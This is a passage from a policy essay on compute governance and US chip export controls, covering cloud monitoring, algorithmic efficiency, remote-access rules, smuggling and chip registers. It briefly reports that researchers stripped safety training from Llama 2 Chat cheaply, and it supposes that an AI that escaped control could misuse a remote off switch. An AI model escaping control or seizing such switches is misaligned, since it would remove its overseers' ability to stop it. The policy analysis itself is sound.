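A rival supply chain would weaken this control. Market share gives little sign of one so far, but it is a poor measure of China's ability to supply itself. China's three main foundries together had 8.5% of the contract market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Most of China's recent expansion has been in older types of chip, and it could lose share worldwide and still make enough AI chips for a few important projects. Horinger already runs on Huawei's own designs.

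Concentration also gives the few governments with authority over Nvidia, TSMC or ASML influence over who gets advanced chips, and everyone else has to live with their decisions.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Cloud companies could provide visibility, because they bill customers by the chip-hour and already know how much compute each one uses. They can also learn something about the work from its network traffic, without reading a customer's code. Chips that serve a finished model constantly receive questions and send answers over the internet, while chips that train one mostly read data stored nearby. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, rented enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the law could require its cloud company to tell the regulator, which would then know about the model months before its release.

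The US government could change the allocation of compute by reserving part of its national research resource for work on public health or defences against AI misuse. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving people cash and letting them decide what to buy. That is a good argument for helping researchers in general, but a weaker one if the government wants a particular defence to exist before the threat does.

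But public money is limited. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that Microsoft alone was reportedly spending as much on data centres as the United States or the European Union had committed to chip subsidies. It also suggests that governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to adjust the pace of AI progress. To have much effect, the reserve would have to be large compared with what the companies own, and buying that much compute would now be extremely expensive.

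A regulator could enforce its rules by making access to compute depend on following them. Larkfield might have to submit an audit before its cloud company let it run a model on a large scale, and lose access if it broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues want the regulator to decide who gets access, because a cloud company earns money by granting it. Even then, this works only if the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google rents out chips and trains its own models, so it would have to cut off its own access.

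### What better algorithms do to the argument

Compute governance works best when a dangerous capability takes a lot of computation, that computation is expensive, and only a large data centre can perform it. All three conditions are becoming less true.

If better algorithms cut the compute that a capability needs by the same factor every year, the amount after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, after four years it will be 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about an eighth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 10²⁶ / 6⁴, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

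Chips are also getting cheaper. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so each operation costs a quarter to a third as much after four years. A capability that takes a $140 million training run today would, after four years, cost roughly $500,000 at the threefold rate, which a mid-sized company could afford, or $30,000 at the sixfold rate, which a determined individual could afford.

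Nobody knows with much confidence how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over four years, the fall at the high end of this range is about 70 times as large as at the low end. Performance here means how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly. Sastry and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trend will last.

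### The reply that the frontier moves too

Defenders of compute governance answer that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued for four years, the largest site would have more than 100 times the capacity of today's largest, and its owner would also have the better algorithms. Matching today's AI capabilities would cost far less, but the newest capabilities would still appear first at a few very large companies, where regulators could find them.

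This gives society some warning. At the threefold rate, it would be a little over four years before a cluster of 1,000 chips could achieve in a month a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, it would be about two and a half years. Sastry and colleagues propose using the largest, most governable clusters in the meantime to build defences against what smaller ones will later be able to do.

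The reply is good if what matters is being ahead. A bank with a better model than its attackers may find and fix the holes in its software first. But some harms depend on an absolute level of ability. A model good enough to help someone make a pandemic virus stays good enough after better models appear. Better models might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine. For harms like this, compute governance can delay access to the capability but can't prevent it permanently.

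The reply also holds only if the dangerous models are the big general ones. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at the task after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that much in three days. A specialised model trained with a similar amount of computing power might help someone design a weapon. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But a threshold that low covers many harmless models, and it works only for fields that officials already know to worry about.

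Even a large model takes little compute to modify once it has been trained. Researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The altered model answered the great majority of harmful requests. No realistic limit on chips could have stopped them, so this kind of misuse has to be prevented before the weights become public.

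Finally, extra compute might stop producing better models. Developers with modest clusters could then catch up with those that have the largest, and the regulator would no longer be able to focus on a few companies. The growth of the largest data centres suggests that developers don't expect this soon, though companies have overinvested before.

### Training spread across many sites

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this is no longer a safe assumption. A well-funded developer could now spread a large training run across sites small enough to escape registration, although this would be less efficient and the largest runs would still be very expensive. The conclusion is partly extrapolated from smaller published experiments.

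Rahman recommends encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining company accounts and requiring registration of clusters that exceed set thresholds for memory as well as computing performance. These measures would make secret training harder to organise, but they depend on records and informants, whereas advocates of compute governance had hoped to rely mostly on the size of the buildings.

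### Surveillance and concentrated power

The ability to see and control compute is dangerous if misused. In their summary of the 2024 report, Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned" and warn that this ability could threaten civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

Surveillance is the most immediate danger. People now use computers for their health, money, politics and private conversations, so monitoring computation can expose almost any part of their lives. Cloud records could also reveal a company's unreleased products or how much it would cost a rival to copy them. A regulator that collected this information from every large developer would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later work for a company it had monitored. A leak could speed up the spread of the capabilities the rules were meant to contain.

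Officials who control access to chips could also deny computing power to companies that criticise them and favour companies that support them politically. Large companies might persuade the regulator to keep compute from their competitors. Requiring several parties to approve a training run is supposed to prevent any one of them from acting alone, but it also lets each party block work that would benefit everyone else. If regulators required a remote off switch, a hacker or an AI system that had escaped control might learn to use it.

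Governments already use such powers in new ways, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. Whether or not the danger justified this, governments could also use a power over chips for purposes that the legislators who created it never discussed.

Governing compute also has an economic cost. Programmers can usually try an idea without asking anyone, which is a large part of why computing has contributed so much to growth. A rule that at first covers only a few giant clusters could eventually require ordinary companies to ask permission as they use more compute.

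### The proposed safeguards

The main safeguard Sastry and colleagues propose is to exclude small-scale computing from regulation. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to large collections of these chips would not cover laptops or games consoles. Checks on customers who rent enough of these chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would affect only large companies.

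This safeguard protects privacy well, but it conflicts with the goal of controlling a fixed capability. As algorithms improve, the regulator must either lower its threshold and watch more people, or keep the threshold and lose control of the capability. Scher and colleagues favoured a very low threshold in 2025, proposing an international agreement that would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which a university department might own. Sastry and colleagues prefer to accept that some capabilities will escape control and to prepare defences against them. That is the better choice for most risks, though it helps little against a capability that nobody can defend against.

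They would also limit what the regulator learns. A cloud company might report the number and type of chips a customer used and for how long, but not the customer's data. Future technology might let a developer prove it had followed a rule by sending only a yes or no. Such methods would make monitoring more acceptable, but most still need research.

Restrictions on compute would apply only where preventing harm in advance is justified, such as when a catastrophe would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Regulators would review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because an outdated rule can be too strict as well as too loose. There is a precedent in American law, which requires officials to review the list of dangerous pathogens at least every two years.

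The remaining safeguards concern the regulator. Sastry and colleagues would have the law restrict which controls it can impose, which information it can request and whom it can regulate. The public could comment on draft rules, inspectors could investigate the agency, whistleblowers would have protection, and companies could challenge decisions in court. These limits are sensible but would do much less in a country without independent courts, whose government might still want access to an international chip register in return for joining it.

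## Export controls: deciding who may buy or rent advanced chips

The United States already governs compute on a large scale through export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which companies abroad may buy advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 it has claimed some authority over who may rent them. BIS has tightened and loosened the rules several times since 2022, partly because officials disagree about whether selling American chips to China helps a rival or keeps it dependent on them.

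### How a chip control works

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, but each counts double, so the result is the same. The main limit is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

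The next test is where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. Exporters need a licence to ship to China, most of the Middle East and other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to supply a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, so a Beijing company can't avoid the rule by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary.

BIS then decides whether to grant the licence. It will almost certainly refuse under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each application under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore loosen a control substantially by switching from the first policy to the second, without taking any chip off the list.

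Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and might never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers them if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, even after the chips are built into a foreign server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the agency's reach over foreign-made goods again in December 2024. BIS has also applied this reasoning to China's own chips. In May 2025 it warned that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in breach of US rules, so anyone using them "risks violating" those rules too, according to Mondaq. The warning matters much less to companies that have already lost their American suppliers and customers than to those that still need them.

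### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first chip controls date from October 7, 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the controls have aimed from the start to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models with military and civilian uses.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded the performance limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower links, and sold them legally in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. It also set a lower performance limit for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to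 replace a large one. At the same time, the bureau added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers can't serve without a licence. Foundries abroad then needed a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It divided the world into three tiers:

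- Companies based in 18 close allies could get chips there without an individual licence.
- China, Russia and other embargoed countries remained essentially shut out.
- Everyone else needed a licence, approved status for their data centres or an exception for small orders, and many purchases counted towards a national quota.

The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. Its stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

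Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in force, but it became less clear how they applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS didn't clarify this until May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance that these subsidiaries need licences too. By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached these subsidiaries, according to an industry source in investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026). Though only one person's estimate, the figure suggests that a year of uncertainty about an existing rule can matter as much as a new rule.

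### H200 sales to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says the sales would strengthen American national security.

Part of the reasoning seems to have been that Huawei was catching up. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites reports that White House officials found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that they expected Huawei to make "a few million" of one Ascend model in 2026. If China could soon buy equivalent machines at home, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia money and achieve little. But the CloudMatrix uses 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, so each Huawei chip is still far behind. The committee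 made a similar objection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in January. It moved chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

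The seller has to certify that the exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Its total shipments to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The chips also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for this test on their way to a foreign customer, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

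Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Licensing figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19 show that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 by May, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export to China. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, but Alibaba for only 75,000 of about 950,000. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 150,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

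The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, before BIS approved the company's chip purchase. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved theirs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review (*U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). Nvidia replied that the process took over half a year and came with strict conditions.

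Few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May. In August, Beijing began approving deliveries case by case and made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It has since stopped all H200 shipments there, including those the US had approved.

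### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer that can't import a chip can still use one over the internet. Demand for AI chips grew rapidly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) argues that remote access was more attractive than smuggling because it appeared to be legal.

In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop it. Unusually, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule took effect on November 19.

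Suppose a Japanese data-centre company orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The rule would apply as follows:

1. The chips are on the control list and are going to a data centre outside the United States, so the rule covers the sale.
2. The seller adds up the TPP available to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million. Here the total is 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million, so the sale needs a licence if the seller knows about the plan.
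3. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. BIS reviews the application case by case. It allows no general exceptions, but rentals used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests videos or products, are excluded if the exporter reports them.
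5. The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese company first rents out 700 of the chips to the Shanghai developer (11.1 million TPP) and later raises this to 800 (12.7 million), it must get a licence itself.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries.

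The limit equals about 750 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, on estimates from the National Law Review commentary:

| Chip | TPP | Against the 21,000 TPP limit for case-by-case sales to China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Below | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Below | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Above | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Above | 223 |

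This is a low limit for a rule aimed at frontier AI. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. A low limit makes it harder to split a large training run between data centres, and BIS adds together sites that share work or data "as a unified whole". But a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, which would be plenty for running models and for many experiments. If the company used all of those chips for one training run, BIS would probably treat the sites as linked, but it would first have to discover that they were being used together.

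The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese company could therefore face stricter limits when renting chips in Japan than in Virginia, which is strange if the concern is what the company might do with the computing power.

Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions every month. These reports include the quantity, the final destination and any further users (National Law Review, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, as a Malaysian competitor must. American companies still need a licence to rent more than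 the limit to Chinese customers.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have foreign foundries make them. Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300s, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. These early effects suggest that companies expect BIS to enforce the rule, though we can't tell from them where Moonshot will get its computing power instead.

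### Does the department have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out a chip's computing power doesn't obviously involve any of these, since the customer never receives the chip. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it's unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

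BIS's legal position looks safer when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that the seller knows will serve Chinese customers, because the shipment is an export and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. A data centre that bought its chips years ago and takes on a new Chinese customer hasn't exported anything. BIS calls the change of use a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. That gives BIS an argument even though the chips don't move. An opponent can reply that renting out computing power is a service and transfers no item to the customer, as BIS's own earlier advice implied.

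BIS also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. The rule from that month restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads this phrase as including a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and a company that relied on the earlier cloud advice would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

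### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle at least the question of remote access. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres and ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier text 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By November the White House was contributing provisions on overseas data centres, though it hadn't endorsed the bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

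The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies to restrict what companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. The administration would then impose controls that apply to those companies abroad. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the agreed text lets them do so with US permission. Allies stand to lose a lot of business, since ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

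Congressional leaders have agreed to put both bills into the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. As of December 4, negotiators hadn't released the final compromise text, which both chambers still had to approve. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law.

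### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese buyers have also broken the rules. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets whose separate reports suggest that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The estimated range for total smuggling is wide because nobody counts the chips that get through. Smuggling would be a nuisance at the low end of that range but could supply several frontier developers at the high end.

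Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, report that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the claim unfounded. On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

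The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, a large customer could have kept receiving chips for about a year after investigators became suspicious. If not, BIS has cut off an innocent company after a newspaper scandal. Regulators will make both kinds of mistake when export controls depend on a seller's paperwork and a small number of investigators.

### The case that the controls work

Even with these leaks, China has far less computing power than the United States. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the US total of about 6.89 million.

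Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who opposes the new bills, gives a more impressive number in Townhall: 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This can be reconciled with the figure above. If Huawei shipped the same number in the second half, and each chip had between a fifth and an eighth of a B300's power, the year's total would equal about 143,000 to 229,000 B300s, only 2% to 3% of the American figure. None of these numbers comes from Huawei, and White House officials were expecting "a few million" chips, so Huawei's actual output could be well outside this range.

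Chinese companies also behave as though they need American chips. They have rented them abroad and smuggled them, and sellers have applied to export 3.4 million to them. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. If the 880,000 chips that BIS approved were all H200s, they would equal about 258,000 B300s by TPP. That is more than Huawei's whole output for the year, as estimated by the Institute for Progress. The approved sales could therefore add more to China's computing power in the short run than Huawei can.

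In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the Republican chairmen of two House committees said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened the American advantage. Outsiders can't check the evidence the chairmen saw, and one of them, Brian Mast, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### The case that they speed up Chinese substitution

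Tiahrt compares chip controls with earlier controls on satellites. In 1998 Congress, with his vote, put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built and advertised satellites without American parts, and it took Congress nearly 15 years to loosen the rules. In his view, chip controls are likewise giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those sales pay for the next generation of Huawei chips, and as programmers write more software for them, switching back to Nvidia becomes harder.

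This account is plausible, but China has long wanted to replace foreign chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as local ones improve. Beijing also limited H200 imports after Washington allowed them, which is hard to explain if American controls were the main reason it turned to Huawei. Defenders of the substitution argument can answer that Beijing learned from four years of changing American rules not to depend on Nvidia. They may be right, but in that case selling chips now would do little to reverse that.

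The satellite comparison also leaves out manufacturing capacity. European companies could build satellites without American parts, whereas China still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. If Huawei can already sell every good chip it can make, extra demand won't help it much until its suppliers build more factories. Selling H200s would then add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. That would change if Huawei had unsold chips, or if guaranteed sales let its suppliers invest enough to solve their production problems. A government could also allow sales of older chips while still restricting the machines, an option people overlook when they treat "export controls" as a single policy.

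### What the lag of Chinese models can tell us

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Supporters of the controls say this shows that China has failed to catch up, while critics say seven months is a small lead for such a large effort.

Neither conclusion follows, because we don't know what the lag would have been without the controls. It might have been two months, or it might still have been seven if other problems were slowing Chinese companies down. The controls also took years to have their full effect, since developers could use older stocks of chips, legal H800s and rented chips.

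The lag is also surprisingly short given the difference in chip production. If training compute at the frontier doubles every six months, as it did in the years Sastry and colleagues examined, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a 2.2-fold difference in training compute (2^(7/6)). The Institute for Progress estimates imply that the United States makes 43 to 111 times as much computing power as Huawei. Chinese developers must therefore have been making up the difference in other ways, such as using American chips, concentrating their computing power on a few models, finding better algorithms, or training on the outputs of American models. Closing the rental market would affect only some of these methods.

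A country can also have one excellent model but too few chips to run it for millions of users or to test hundreds of new ideas, a disadvantage that comparing the best models doesn't reveal. Substitution is a prediction about the next decade, so a lag in 2025 can't refute it. Better evidence would be Huawei's output of working chips over several years and the share of new Chinese models trained on them.

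### Advantage over China and safety

Most of these rules exist to keep the United States technologically ahead. The January rule on H200s refers to American "technological superiority", and its conditions concern military use, domestic supply and unauthorised users. A buyer doesn't have to show that it tests its models for dangerous abilities or protects their weights from theft. The Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety policy because it offered chips in exchange for meeting safety and security conditions, but BIS has rescinded it.

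The two aims overlap when an export control keeps advanced chips from a government or group that would use them to cause mass harm. Export controls also leave fewer developers at the frontier, which makes the frontier easier to regulate. A country with a long lead could also slow down and test its models more carefully without falling behind. But this helps safety only if the country does slow down, and a government that sees AI as a race has a reason to speed up instead.

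The aims of safety and advantage conflict over who should be able to buy or rent chips. A careful laboratory in Shanghai might be a safer customer than a careless one in California, but the controls stop only the Shanghai laboratory. A Chinese company that rents chips in Japan leaves records with the data centre and can lose access overnight. If the new rule drives it to use Huawei chips at home, it may have less computing power, which serves the aim of advantage, but no outside regulator will be able to see how it uses them.

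Bargaining over chip access creates another conflict. If Washington and Beijing ever agree to limit dangerous AI development, they will need something to offer each other and a way to check that both comply. Access to American chips could provide both, as long as China still wants them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials have expressed concern about trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. People who care mainly about American advantage would share that concern, while those who care mainly about safety might accept a trade if China offered verifiable limits on training in return. The 
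second group would worry more about whether China will still need American chips by the time the two governments negotiate.

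## Tracking chips and verifying how they are used

A chip exported from the United States under a valid licence may be in another country a year later, or in use by a customer not named on the licence. Compliance with a limit on training would be even harder to check, because a regulator would need to know what thousands of chips had computed. Governments can start by keeping a register of chips and visiting data centres. They could also make cloud companies check their customers, use timed signals to confirm where chips are, or require features inside the chips that record or limit their work. The simpler methods are available now but reveal little about what chips are doing, and the features that would reveal the most don't exist yet.

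### Registers and inspections

A register would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report any sale or move. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways of checking compliance with international AI agreements, proposes tracking each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. Few manufacturers would have to take part, because only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor.

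A register is basically a database, so governments could build one soon. For now, outsiders have to piece the information together. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has catalogued hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

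A new register would also miss older chips unless their owners declared them. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, those chips would make up an eighth of it after three years. That small share might still be enough for a dangerous training run.

Someone also has to check that the entries are true. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip at a site. Suppose a company has secretly sold 5% of them. If inspectors check 60 places at random, the chance of finding at least one chip missing is

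1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%, and it is about the same for a site of 5,000 chips as for one of 100,000.

This works only if inspectors can recognise a real chip. American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). In that case, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which some $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. Inspectors should therefore switch on the servers they sample and electronically verify the chips' identities.

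Even a correct count of chips doesn't show who is using them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips there. If so, nobody had smuggled those chips to China by the day of the count, but customers in China could still have been using them over the internet.

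Registers reveal little about ordinary people, because they leave out phones and laptops. They would reveal more about companies. A rival who saw the register could work out how much computing power a company had, and a list of every large site would be useful to a saboteur.

### Checks on cloud customers

A register might show that a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, but only the company knows who rents them. A know-your-customer scheme would require the company to establish each large customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose in renting the chips. The November export rule already pushes overseas data centres towards such checks.

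The provider's ordinary records also help it estimate the size of a training run. Besides chip-hours and network traffic, Ansari lists the type of chips a customer uses, the connections between them and the power they draw. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, rents 100,000 H100s for 29 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the provider knows the training run was no larger than that. If its records also show that the chips ran at 40% of capacity, the estimate falls to about 10²⁶.

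Software can help identify what kind of work chips are doing. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, a classifier would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Ignoring jobs that use few chip-hours would remove many of the errors.

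Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers could also mislabel reinforcement learning, because much of it looks like answering ordinary users.

A provider that doesn't read its customers' code or data can't tell what a model is learning, because training on medical records may look much like training on computer viruses. The provider also can't see what a customer does elsewhere. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers count chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. If the first warning came at 10% of the threshold, a customer could reach the threshold without triggering a warning by splitting its work evenly between 11 providers. To catch this, somebody would have to add up the providers' counts and identify customers with the same owner. The scheme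 wouldn't cover developers that use their own data centres.

Checking how chips are used intrudes on privacy more than a register does. A start-up might have to explain its plans to Google or Microsoft, which rent out chips but also develop competing models. Counting chip-hours without asking about the customer's purpose would reveal less, but it would also give the government less evidence for identifying suspicious customers.

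### Location verification

A trusted server can check where a chip is by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

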